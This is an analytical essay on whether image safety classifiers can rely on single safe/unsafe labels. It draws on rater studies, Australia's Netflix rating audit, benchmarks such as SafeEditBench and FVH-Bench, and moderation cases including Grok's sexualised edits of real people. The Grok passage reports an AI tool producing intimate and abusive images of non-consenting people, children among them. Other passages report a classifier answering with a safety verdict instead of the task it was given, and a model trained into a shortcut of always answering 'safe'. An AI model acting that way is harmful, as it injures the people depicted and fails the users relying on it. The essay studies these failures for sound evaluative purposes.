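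Wang and colleagues describe one DIVE pair involving a racial slur that every Black rater called safe and every other rater called unsafe. The raters may have disagreed about values, or some may have lacked context. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) uses a reclaimed slur as an example of missing context, because whether the word is hateful depends on who is using it. Black raters may have recognised a use of the word that others didn't. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without explaining that use to the other raters. If they then changed their answers, they had lacked context. If they understood the use and still objected, the disagreement was about values.

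### What better instructions could remove

Several of the disagreements in the comments look avoidable. Researchers could tell raters to ignore distorted faces, or ask about image quality separately. They could also specify whether the viewer will see the prompt, and replace "others" with a named audience, such as adults using a general search engine. These changes would make the error floor easier to estimate without requiring anyone to give up a moral view.

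The trained raters give a rough idea of how much agreement a written standard can produce. On average, 4.09 of the five gave the same answer about a DIVE pair, even though the researchers had favoured pairs that split opinion. But all five had called more than a third of DIVE's pairs safe, against the submitter's view, and these pairs raise the average. We also don't know how much the raters would have agreed without the training, because nobody asked for their own opinions first.

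High agreement among annotators doesn't make their standard correct, because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, they can all misread a concept in the same way. If annotators followed a rule that every bare breast is unsafe, they would agree almost perfectly that the self-examination photograph is unsafe, but a medical publisher would still reject that label.

Unclear wording may also be a smaller problem than subjectivity for offensive material. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes earlier research that sorted disagreements about offensive language into sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found subjectivity to be the most common. Instructions can reduce even subjective disagreement in the data by telling raters to apply the operator's standard instead of their own. Raters who think the standard is wrong can still apply it accurately, but their labels will not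 show that they disagree with it.

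## Tests of automatic raters against human decisions

If people can reach similar verdicts by following a written standard, a program might be able to follow that standard too. Australia changed its law in 2014 to let programs rate films and games, because its Board could not keep up with the number appearing online. If the minister has approved a program, its ratings now count as the Board's own. The government's test of one of these programs is the strongest evidence that simple labels can work.

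### Netflix's tool and the Australian Board

Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018) describes the government's trial, from December 2016 to May 2018, of a tool Netflix built to rate its films and series under Australian rules. Trained government assessors watched titles the tool had already rated, then recommended a rating for each, and the Board made the final decision. In the first phase, the assessors audited 119 titles, most of which they had picked to test changes to the tool, and Netflix adjusted it as problems emerged. In the second phase, they audited a random sample of 127 of the 473 titles the tool had rated in late 2017.

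The tool and the Board gave the same rating to 117 of the 127 titles, or 92%. The tool rated five titles one category higher than the Board did and five one category lower.

The audit lists both ratings for every title, so we can turn them into binary labels by drawing a line at each possible place, and then count the disagreements:

| Where the line falls | Titles the Board put above it | Of these, titles the tool put below it | Other titles the tool put above it | Titles on which they agreed |
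| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between G and PG | 119 | 1 | 0 | 126 |
| Between PG and M | 85 | 0 | 3 | 124 |
| Between M and MA 15+ | 35 | 4 | 1 | 122 |
| Between MA 15+ and R 18+ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 126 |

The third line matters most because legal restrictions begin at MA 15+. The tool and the Board agreed there on 122 of 127 titles, or 96%. A tool that never restricted anything would have agreed with the Board on 92 titles, or 72%, so some of that agreement takes no skill. But the inter-rater reliability, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.90. DIVE's public raters reached only 0.24, though on pictures that researchers had selected for disagreement.

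The tool's mistakes look more serious from a parent's point of view. It missed 4 of the 35 titles that the Board restricted (11%), including the drama series *Alias Grace*. These misses have little effect on overall accuracy because restricted titles made up only about a quarter of the sample. With only 35 restricted titles, the true share of misses could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 26%.

### Why a rating could be too high but never too low

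The government assessed whether the tool's decisions were "broadly consistent" with the Board's, using a definition it had agreed with Netflix. A rating one category too high could pass if the case was borderline, but a rating that was too low always failed. The tool also had to supply relevant consumer advice. Of the 127 decisions, 118 passed, including all five that were too high. Five failed because the rating was too low and four because of the advice.

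Australian Classification explains that a lower rating would not protect viewers adequately. The definition does not penalize a borderline false positive. That is fairly reasonable for a streaming service, since adults can still watch a film that is rated too high. It would be a poor way to assess a classifier whose "unsafe" label removes a picture for everyone.

The definition is also hard to reconcile with the report's account of borderline cases, where the arguments for the higher and lower ratings are equally valid. If any of the five low ratings were borderline, they were as defensible as the five high ones. The definition treats them differently in order to protect viewers, so the 93% pass rate partly reflects that preference.

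There are two other reasons for caution. The Board's task was to decide whether the tool's rating matched its own, so members may have leaned towards the tool's answer in close cases. The sample also contained little extreme material. The Board rated none of the 127 titles R 18+ and refused none, and Netflix says it does not carry material that the Board would probably refuse.

The tool's task was also easier than an image classifier's. Australian Classification's *Industry classifications* defines a classification tool as a questionnaire, program or other interface that applies logic rules based on the official criteria. The 2018 report describes such tools as analysing data about what a film contains. The audit therefore supports claim (b), that one label is enough under a stated rulebook, when a person or program has already described the content well. It doesn't show that a program can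 produce that description from the pictures.

### Later checks and what they can't measure

The Classification Board still checks the tools. In 2024–25 it thoroughly checked 46 of the Netflix tool's decisions and replaced 32 (70%). Of these changes, 22 affected only the consumer advice, eight lowered the rating and two raised it, so the high replacement rate does not necessarily mean that the tool has become much worse since the pilot.

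The Board's changes to the tool's advice can be minor. During the pilot, the tool put the word "strong" before every item in its advice for the second season of *13 Reasons Why*, while the Board used the word once for the whole list. The Board also left the sex scenes out of its advice because they were not strong. In another case, the Board cut the tool's mention of blood and gore, although the government thought viewers would find it useful.

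The selection of cases matters even more. The Board checks a decision thoroughly when it suspects a mistake, or when there are complaints, media coverage or material that worries the public. The ten changed ratings are 22% of the Netflix decisions that it checked thoroughly, but only 0.4% of the 2,237 decisions that the tool made that year. The true error rate probably lies between the two. The random audit's figure of 8% falls in that range, so the later checks don't clearly show that the tool has got better or worse.

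The same report covers other tools and people whom the government has accredited to rate films and games:

| Who made the decisions | Decisions | Thorough checks | Ratings changed | Only the advice changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netflix tool | 2,237 | 46 | 10 | 22 |
| Amazon tool | 3,907 | 22 | 5 | 2 |
| Spherex tool | 1,110 | 19 | 4 | 7 |
| Accredited people | 2,958 | 79 | 27 | 22 |

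The Board changed 34% of the human ratings it checked and between 21% and 23% of each tool's. Targeted checks can therefore lead to many changes in human ratings as well as automatic ones. These figures don't show that the tools are more accurate, because the Board may have chosen the human and automatic cases differently.

A fourth tool, for mobile and online games, relies on a questionnaire that developers fill in. It made 394,619 decisions in the year. Officials and the Board checked about 4,600 of them and changed 83%. They looked especially for shooting games, gore and simulated gambling, and the Board says such targeting produces more changes than random selection does. More than six in seven of the changed ratings went up, which could mean that developers understate what is in their games, or that the checkers looked mainly for games with low ratings and strong content.

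### A British tool that leaves the rating to people

The British board uses AI to mark material such as violence, nudity and strong language for a person to review (BBFC, 2026). Its Compliance Officers alone decide the rating and write the content advice. The board built the tool to help it rate the whole HBO Max catalogue before the service opened in Britain in March 2026. The project took six months, and the BBFC estimates that without the tool it would have taken about 1,570 working days of officers' time.

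Netflix's Australian tool applies rules to a description, whereas the British tool helps produce the description and people apply the rules. The British arrangement suits content whose rating depends on tone or on the attitude a film conveys toward what it shows. It can still fail if the tool misses a scene that the officer relies on it to find. A second person who watched a random sample of titles in full could measure how often that happens.

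### The same images under five rulebooks

Image classifiers usually have to judge harm from a single frame. SafeEditBench, a benchmark by Piao and colleagues, tests whether they can also switch from one set of rules to another. Its images come from the test set of LlavaGuard, a family of safety classifiers that sort pictures into nine categories of harm. For each unsafe image, Piao and colleagues used an image editor to make a nearly identical version without the harmful part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. A classifier therefore can't succeed just by recognising the general look of a violent scene.

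Google's Gemini model wrote the five rulebooks under which people labelled the 62 pairs of images. The rulebooks differ in kind as well as in strictness:

- **Rulebook 1** permits offensive, hateful and shocking material unless it involves something like targeted harassment, a call to attack a particular person or malicious impersonation. None of the images is unsafe under it.
- **Rulebook 2** permits sexual material but bans gratuitous gore, the promotion of violent ideologies and the glorification of self-harm.
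- **Rulebooks 3 and 4** are meant to match mainstream opinion, although the fourth also bans pictures that glorify sadness.
- **Rulebook 5** bans any kiss or physical intimacy. Under it, 59% of the images are unsafe.

These labels alone set a limit on what claim (a), that one fixed label suffices, can achieve. Every image that is unsafe under rulebook 5 is safe under rulebook 1, so a fixed label must be wrong under one of the two. If both rulebooks count equally, no fixed label can have an average error below

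$$\frac{0.59}{2} = 29.5\%$$

however good the classifier is. The figure applies to two deliberately extreme rulebooks, and the error would be much smaller for two ordinary companies with similar rules.

Piao and colleagues gave each model an image and a rulebook and asked for a verdict. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged images that really are unsafe) and recall R (the share of unsafe images that the model flags):

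$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Under rulebook 1, no image counts as unsafe, so F1 is not useful and the score is instead the percentage of images that the model labeled safe.

| Model | Rulebook 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL, a general model | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 49.3 |
| GLM-4V, a general model | 0 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 68.0 | 73.4 | 36.7 |
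| ShieldGemma 2 | 44.9 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 37.3 | 51.1 | 30.6 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49.2 | 16.7 | 31.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 45.7 |
| QwenGuard-7B, from the LlavaGuard family | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 | 36.1 |

None of these models applied the permissive rulebook well. Every image was safe under its rules, but Qwen2.5-VL labeled more than half of them unsafe, and GLM-4V labeled all of them unsafe. The dedicated safety classifiers did no better on average than Qwen2.5-VL, which had no special safety training.

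The high scores under rulebook 5 are less impressive than they look, because a program that calls every image unsafe would beat every model in the table. Its recall would be 1 and its precision would be 0.59, the share of images that are unsafe, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.59/1.59, or about 0.74 (74 on the table's scale). GLM-4V's 73.4 is about what we would expect from a model that calls nearly everything unsafe. The low scores under rulebooks 2 and 3 may also be partly an effect of the measure, because F1 tends to fall when unsafe images are rare. It is therefore safer to compare models under the same rulebook than to compare scores across rulebooks.

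### Training on one rulebook

Piao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL on one rulebook and tested it on all five. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce correct answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

| Training | Rulebook 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning on rulebook 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
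| Reinforcement learning on rulebook 1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuning on rulebook 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on rulebook 5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Fine-tuning on the most permissive rulebook left the model unable to apply other rulebooks. The correct answer in training was always "safe", so the model could score perfectly without using the image or the rules. It then kept answering "safe" under rulebooks that classified many of the images as unsafe.

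This result is clear evidence of the danger of training data that contains only one answer, but weaker evidence about ordinary rulebooks, under which some pictures are safe and others unsafe. Fine-tuning on rulebook 5 is closer to the ordinary case and did much less damage. The score under rulebook 5 rose by 14 points, the score under rulebook 1 fell by about 7, and the others changed by less than 4. Piao and colleagues conclude that models trained on extreme rulebooks fail to generalise. Their figures support this for the most permissive rulebook but only partly for the strictest.

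Reinforcement learning avoided the collapse but taught the model little. After training on rulebook 1, the model still labelled half of the images unsafe under that rulebook. An operator with one permanent rulebook might reasonably prefer fine-tuning, which gave by far the best result under rulebook 5. Fine-tuning's drawback appears when the operator changes the rules, as the BBFC does every few years.

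### Teaching a model to read a rulebook

Piao and colleagues designed a training method, SafeGuard-VL, to make a model follow whichever rulebook it receives. The full method has two stages.

In the first stage, the model learns to describe harmful images without judging them. Qwen2.5-VL tends to describe such images vaguely, leaving out blood or nudity. Piao and colleagues therefore collected about 100,000 images, had Qwen2.5-VL caption them, and had a more permissive model add the missing details while changing as little else as possible. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL on the corrected captions. The idea is that a model has to identify what is in an image before it can apply any rule to it.

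The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model receives an image and a written rulebook, gives a verdict with reasons, and earns a reward if the verdict matches the label for that image and rulebook. The same image can have different correct answers under different rulebooks, so memorising one verdict per image doesn't work.

The method raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on UnsafeBench, a public test set whose categories come from OpenAI's content rules, from 41.7 to 67.0 after the first training stage and 72.2 after both. Without the corrected captions, the first stage raised the score only to 53.2, so learning to describe harm accurately made a large difference.

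UnsafeBench applies only one rulebook, so it can't show whether the model learned to switch between rulebooks. On SafeEditBench, Piao and colleagues tested two versions that had skipped the first stage. The version trained on LlavaGuard's ordinary data averaged 46.9, slightly below the untrained model's 49.3, and the version trained on edited pairs like those in the benchmark averaged 50.4. The paper calculates its overall scores differently, but the better version still beats the untrained model by only about one point. With so few images, a one-point gain could easily be chance.

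The method has a clearer advantage over the existing safety classifiers. QwenGuard-7B, which was fine-tuned on the same LlavaGuard data, scores 84.6 on LlavaGuard's test but only 43.6 on UnsafeBench, where the reinforcement-learning version reaches 62.4. QwenGuard-7B also lost much of its ability to do other tasks. When Piao and colleagues showed it an image of a street, asked how many cars were coming, and told it to reply with a single letter, it wrote a safety assessment instead.

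Another of their examples is a picture of an old revolver in a museum-like display. Rulebook 2 allows pictures of weapons in historical or educational settings. QwenGuard-7B labeled the picture unsafe because it showed a firearm, while the reinforcement-learning version took the setting into account and labeled it safe. This is how claim (b) should work. The rulebook names an exception, and the classifier detects it in the picture. Judging by the scores so far, current classifiers do this too unreliably for an operator to switch to a new rulebook without testing the results.

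### What happened when Google relabelled the images

SafeEditBench's rulebooks are artificial, so Google's relabelling of UnsafeBench is a useful comparison. The relabelling covered the 603 images closest to Google's own three categories, and so few still counted as violent or dangerous that the ShieldGemma Team stopped using F1 for violence and danger. *ShieldGemma 2* instead reports how well each classifier avoided flagging the images that Google considered harmless. Converted into false positives, the results are:

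| Classifier and rulebook | Harmless images flagged for violence | Harmless images flagged for danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LlavaGuard with its own rulebook | 87.0% | 72.7% |
| LlavaGuard with Google's rulebook | 59.9% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with Google's rulebook | 37.5% | 7.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2 with Google's rulebook | 4.1% | 11.3% |

The first row shows the practical problem with claim (a). The people who wrote both rulebooks were trying to describe harmful images sensibly, yet a company that adopted LlavaGuard's verdicts as fixed labels would reject most of the pictures that Google accepts. Part of the gap may come from differences in the questions, since LlavaGuard's instructions cover nine kinds of harm at once.

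Giving LlavaGuard the new rulebook more than halved its false positives for danger, but it still flagged six in ten of the harmless images for violence. The written instructions seem to have only partly changed the standard for violence it learned in training. ShieldGemma 2 did much better, but its developers had trained it on labels that Gemini produced under Google's rules. It may have learned Google's definition of violence without becoming good at applying rulebooks in general, which would fit its weak scores on SafeEditBench.

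If two groups label the same pictures under different rules, the same classifier can rank higher or lower on a benchmark depending on whose labels are used. A score on UnsafeBench is useful to an operator only if the operator's rules resemble those used to label its pictures.

### Test sets without the difficult pictures

A classifier can also score well because its test leaves out images people would disagree on. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an image as it is being generated and repaints any unsafe part. The system depends on a classifier with three categories: safe, nudity and violence.

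The 82,000 training images came from public datasets, including UnsafeBench, and an AI model labeled them. Five candidate models were compared on cases that often cause trouble, such as bikinis, underwear, contact sports, crowds and Greek nude sculpture. The rejected models tended to react to visible skin or to people standing close together. The final rules explicitly class swimwear, medical pictures and classical nudes as safe, so the self-examination photograph already counts as safe under them.

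The chosen model gave each image a score. Dhoot and colleagues removed the images whose scores fell close to the threshold, then divided the rest into training and test sets. This sensibly kept doubtful labels out of the training data, but it also took the borderline cases out of the test. The classifier was right on 88% of the remaining images, but it missed 22% of those labelled as nudity, even though these were supposed to be the clearer cases.

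Accuracy on all images would be a weighted average. If d is the share of images removed and a is the accuracy on them, then

$$\text{accuracy on all images} = 0.88(1 - d) + a\,d$$

If Dhoot and colleagues had removed 15% of the images, and the classifier would have been right on 60% of those, its overall accuracy would be about 84%. The true share is unknown, so this example only illustrates the direction of the effect. The 88% also measures agreement with another AI model's labels, and that model may be wrong in the same way on many similar pictures. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that the labeling model sometimes counts bikini photographs as nudity.

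A fairer test would put the borderline pictures in a separate group, have several people label them, and report the accuracy on each group. An operator could then decide which pictures to send to a reviewer.

### Harm that a picture doesn't show openly

Rules about nudity and violence concern what an image depicts, but an image can also be harmful because of what somebody can do with it. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this functional visual harm. Its examples, none of which needs to contain blood or nudity, include diagrams that make a dangerous procedure easier to follow, forged records, and a cheerful cartoon poster that gives children unsafe advice about medicine.

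In one study, researchers wrote 669 requests for harmful images and sent them to 11 image generators, which refused only 2.45% on average. They then tested safety classifiers on 500 of the resulting images, all of which human reviewers had confirmed as harmful, and on 200 harmless images of the same types.

| Classifier | Harmful images caught | Harmless images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% | 0% |
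| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, image only | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, image and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety rulebook | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 checking separate conditions | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images at almost the same rate, so its verdicts were almost useless for detecting this kind of harm. This is unsurprising, because its standard rules cover sexual material, danger and violence, while many of the test images concern fraud or forgery. The result shows that its "safe" label should not be treated as a general guarantee, but it is weaker evidence of how well the classifier follows its own rules.

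Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, caught nearly three times as many harmful images when it was also given the prompt. The gain might be smaller in practice, because every prompt in the benchmark had to state a clear harmful objective, which a real forger would have good reason to hide.

The last two rows use the same model and still produce one yes-or-no label per image. In the first of them, GPT-5.4 judged each image once against a general rulebook. In the second, it looked for five harmful functions, such as fabricating evidence or imitating an authority. For each function f it asked whether the relevant content was present, whether the harm was substantial, and whether the picture supported that harm. It also checked for an exception, meaning visible context that made the picture harmless. The label follows from the answers:

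$$\text{unsafe} = \bigvee_{f=1}^{5} \big(\text{content}_f \land \text{harm}_f \land \text{support}_f \land \lnot\,\text{exception}_f\big)$$

An image is unsafe if it meets all three conditions for at least one function and no exception applies. Similarly, a work is obscene under the Miller test only if it meets three separate conditions. The method averaged 1.57 model calls per image, so it required little extra computation. With Qwen3-VL, a smaller open model, it raised the share of harmful images caught from 49.8% to 80.4%.

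This is the best result for claim (b) among the image tests. A single label became much more accurate when a capable model applied a more specific rulebook one question at a time, and a reviewer could see from the model's answers why it had flagged a picture. But Zhu and colleagues used the same five functions to write the requests and to design the method, which gives the method an advantage over classifiers built for other purposes. It would still need to be tested on harmful pictures that don't fit any of the five functions.

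The absence of false positives also doesn't show that the classifier's false positive rate is zero. A classifier that wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless images would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none in a sample of 200 harmless images.

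## What platforms and image services have learned in use

Unlike a benchmark, a platform has no correct label for every picture, so it usually learns of a mistake only when somebody complains. Most complaints stay private, but a few have left a public record of what went wrong.

### A breast cancer campaign on Instagram

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink picture on Instagram for a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms with short descriptions, and five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. A nudity classifier automatically removed the post. Instagram's owner, Facebook (now Meta), banned uncovered female nipples, but its written rules made an exception for breast cancer awareness.

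The user appealed to Facebook, which had fewer reviewers than usual because of the pandemic, and then to the Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to review its decisions. Facebook realised its mistake only after the Board chose the case. It restored the post in early December, after the October campaign had ended, and asked the Board to drop the case, arguing that there was no longer any disagreement. The Board refused and overturned the removal.

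The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* reports that the classifier failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese at the top left of the picture. The image therefore contained the context, and a program that read Portuguese could have classified it correctly. The case is good evidence that a classifier can fail to apply an exception in the rules it enforces, but it does little to show that images lack the information a judge needs.

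Facebook wanted the Board to consider only the outcome, not whether a person or a program had made the decision. The Board thought the method mattered. Facebook's rules treated male and female nipples differently, so enforcement mistakes affected mostly women. The Board asked the company to tell users when a program had removed their post, to let them appeal to a person, and to check a random sample of automated removals for errors.

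Meta improved its detection of breast cancer text in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. That is about 83 posts a day, a small workload for a company of Meta's size. The figure isn't a count of wrongful removals, because reviewers may have removed some of the posts themselves, and it excludes any harmless posts that the classifier still removed without review.

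After assessing whether it was feasible, Meta declined to guarantee that users could appeal to a person. The Oversight Board repeated the request when it overturned another removal, of a post about breast self-examination.

### A naked child in a war photograph

An Associated Press photograph from 1972 shows Phan Thi Kim Phuc, a nine-year-old girl, running naked down a road in South Vietnam after napalm burned her. In 2016 the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland included it in a Facebook post about photographs that changed the history of warfare. Facebook removed the picture and suspended Egeland. It also removed copies posted by the newspaper *Aftenposten* and by Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg.

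Facebook first said the photograph was iconic but that it was difficult to allow a picture of a naked child in one case and not in others. After *Aftenposten*'s editor protested in an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the company reversed its decision, citing the picture's historical importance. Kim Phuc, the child in the photograph, was by then in her fifties and supported its use as a historical record.

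Reuters reported the next month that Facebook had used this famous photograph to train its moderators, who learned to remove it despite its history because it showed a naked child in distress who had not consented. The moderators knew the context but had to ignore it under Facebook's rules, so a classifier that applied those rules more accurately would have removed the picture more reliably. Facebook's rule was much like Jacksonville's nudity ban four decades earlier, which Justice Powell had said would catch harmless images, including the naked body of a war victim.

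Facebook then let people share this photograph and said it would allow more newsworthy material that broke its rules. A permanent "safe" label works well for one famous picture, but it doesn't help a moderator judge a new photograph of an unknown child in another war. News value is greatest when a photograph is new, which is also when a moderator has the least information about it.

### Edited pictures of real people

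In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes users undressing children in images and putting them in sexualised positions. Many other pictures were less explicit. Computer Weekly reports that in a study of Grok images by the research group AI Forensics, 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women.

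Suppose a woman posts a picture of herself in a bikini, and someone else uses Grok to turn a colleague's office portrait into a very similar picture. A nudity classifier should give both pictures the same score, since they show the same amount of skin. Only the colleague has been wronged, and the edited picture may not show it. Lowering the threshold enough to flag the edit as unsafe would also remove the picture the woman posted of herself.

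Grok received the original photograph and the instruction to change the clothes, so it had more information than a classifier that receives only the edited image. But that information didn't show whether the user was the person in the photograph or had that person's permission. An operator can require proof of consent or refuse all such edits. Refusing them all also blocks legitimate users, but they lose only a picture with the clothes changed.

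Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three days later, according to Ofcom (2026), X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes a narrower promise to stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal. Under that promise, Grok could still make such a picture for users in places where it was legal, even though the harm to the person shown would be the same.

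By mid-October Ofcom had reached no finding. It had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission is also investigating. Vergnolle argues that X failed before anyone made a picture, because none of its three annual risk reports to the EU assessed Grok and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

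### How American law asks about consent

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish certain intimate pictures online and requires platforms to remove them on request. It treats authentic pictures differently from digital forgeries, which it defines as computer-made intimate pictures that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones.

| Situation | Where consent comes in | Other main conditions |
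| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing an authentic picture of an adult | Indirectly: the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person expected privacy | The person had not exposed what it shows in public or commercially, it is not of public concern, and publication did harm or was meant to |
| Publishing a forgery of an adult | Directly: the person did not consent to publication | The same |
| Publishing either kind of picture of a child | Not part of the test | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse anyone |
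| Asking a platform to remove a picture | The person states in good faith that it is not consensual | A signature, contact details and enough information to find the picture |

Consent has to be voluntary and free of force or deception. Agreeing to have a picture made, or sending it to a partner, does not count as agreeing to its publication, so the same file can be lawful in a private message and criminal on a public page. The criminal provisions also exempt good-faith disclosures for legitimate medical, scientific or educational purposes.

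A classifier can't tell from a picture whether the person shown consented, so the Act (last row of the table) relies on that person to tell the platform. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

This procedure can also remove lawful pictures. The removal provisions do not repeat the exemptions for medicine and education, and they protect a platform that removes a picture in good faith, on facts that make the violation apparent, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. Failing to comply can cost $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Suppose a wrongful removal costs the platform $50 in lost business and every miss leads to the full penalty. The cost formula from Elkan's work then gives a threshold of

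$$\frac{50}{50 + 53{,}088} \approx 0.001$$

so the cheapest policy is to remove a reported picture if there is more than about a 0.1% chance that the complaint is right. Regulators will not penalise every miss, so the real threshold is higher, but the incentive is clear.

The Act also misses much of what Grok produced. It applies to images of exposed intimate parts or sexual activity, so a colleague edited into an ordinary bikini would generally have no claim under it. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, identifies another gap. Read literally, the Act's condition about public or commercial exposure might exclude anyone who has ever sold intimate pictures, even if they never agreed to the picture in dispute.

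The US Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the Take It Down Act's removal duty on 19 May 2026. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler received 15 years in prison for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence. The Act's maximum sentence for publishing a picture is two years if it shows an adult and three if it shows a child, so the 15 years must reflect other crimes or many separate counts.

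The EU has instead targeted the tools, and since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers a company that supplies such a system if these pictures are the system's intended purpose or a foreseeable and reproducible result, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

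### Between showing and removing

Platforms can do more than show a picture to everyone or remove it. Facebook and Instagram put warning screens over some violent pictures, so that people see them only if they choose to. A platform can also hide a picture from children, or leave it on the user's page but stop recommending it to strangers.

A warning screen changes the arithmetic because putting one on a harmless picture costs so little. Let a wrongful block cost 1 and a miss cost 4, as before. Suppose a needless warning costs 0.1, and a warning on a harmful picture prevents three quarters of the harm, leaving a cost of 1. If q is the chance that the picture should count as unsafe, the expected costs are

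$$\text{show: } 4q \qquad \text{warn: } 0.1(1-q) + q \qquad \text{block: } 1-q$$

Warning has the lowest expected loss when q is between about 0.03 and 0.47. At q = 0.4, its expected loss is 0.46, compared with 0.6 for blocking. The exact range depends on the loss values, which are invented.

Intermediate measures such as warnings suit harm to the audience far better than harm to the person in the picture. A warning protects viewers, but it does almost nothing for the woman whose portrait a stranger has edited, because she is harmed by people who want to look. If the loss from a miss stays at 4 behind the warning, warning is worse than showing at any q below 1, and the only sensible choice is between showing and blocking.

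Age limits also depend on technical systems that can fail. During its investigation, Ofcom found that in certain circumstances X showed age-restricted pornography to accounts it had not verified as adult. X fixed the fault after Ofcom raised it. With reduced distribution, users may not notice the restriction and so have no reason to appeal. Appeals can correct mistakes that users do notice, but the correction for the Brazilian campaign came more than a month too late.

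An image generator has fewer options, since it either makes the picture or refuses. Some published rules therefore allow exceptions based on the purpose of the request. Google's general rules for its generative AI, as of December 2024, forbid sexually explicit material made for pornography or sexual gratification, and material that facilitates violence, but allow for exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. In early 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published standard for how its models should behave, similarly ruled out erotica and extreme gore except in settings such as science, history and news where they are appropriate. Under both sets of rules, somebody still has to decide whether the stated purpose is true.

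### Why operators still want a simple rule

Scale is the most obvious reason. Spending ten seconds reviewing each of the 4 billion images that OpenAI's tools produce in a week would take about 11 million hours, which is full-time work for roughly 280,000 people. Speed also matters, because a non-consensual picture can spread irreversibly within hours. Even the Oversight Board accepted that programs may need to remove such pictures, and images of child abuse, before a person reviews them.

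Facebook first defended its removal of the napalm photograph by arguing for consistency. Thousands of moderators can apply "no naked children" in the same way, but if they had to judge which pictures are historically important, they would disagree, and famous people's posts would probably get more careful treatment than anyone else's. Facebook restored the photograph after a prime minister joined the protest, which gives some support to the worry about unequal treatment.

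Simple rules can also reduce how much disturbing material moderators have to view. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said viewing such material had damaged their mental health. Once one person has judged a picture of abuse, a program can recognise identical copies without anyone viewing them.

These are good arguments for a binary label on material that is harmful in almost any setting. They are much weaker for nudity in general. Reviewing a doubtful breast cancer post doesn't expose anyone to horrific material, and a delay of a few hours does little damage if the post stays up in the meantime. The Board similarly accepted fast automated removal for abuse and non-consensual pictures, provided that users could appeal, but not a broad nudity rule enforced by software alone.

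### What complaints leave uncounted

None of these cases shows how often classifiers go wrong. The number of complaints a platform receives about wrongful removals is

$$\text{complaints} = N \times e \times r$$

where N is the number of removals, e is the share that are wrong, and r is the share of wrongly treated users who complain. With 10 million removals, 1,000 complaints could mean that 1% were wrong and one user in a hundred complained. They could equally mean that 0.02% were wrong and half the users complained. The number of errors differs fifty-fold between the two.

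Counting pictures instead of complaints helps only if the sample is representative. AI Forensics studied posts from 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, during the controversy, so its 53% figure does not describe Grok's ordinary output. Vergnolle writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that number from a sample, so it is an estimate and not a minimum.

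The random audit that the Oversight Board recommended would give a reliable estimate of how many automated removals are wrong. If reviewers checked 1,000 removals and found 50 mistakes, the true error rate would probably lie between 3.8% and 6.5%. The share of appeals that succeed is a poorer guide, as it is with film ratings, because people choose which decisions to contest.

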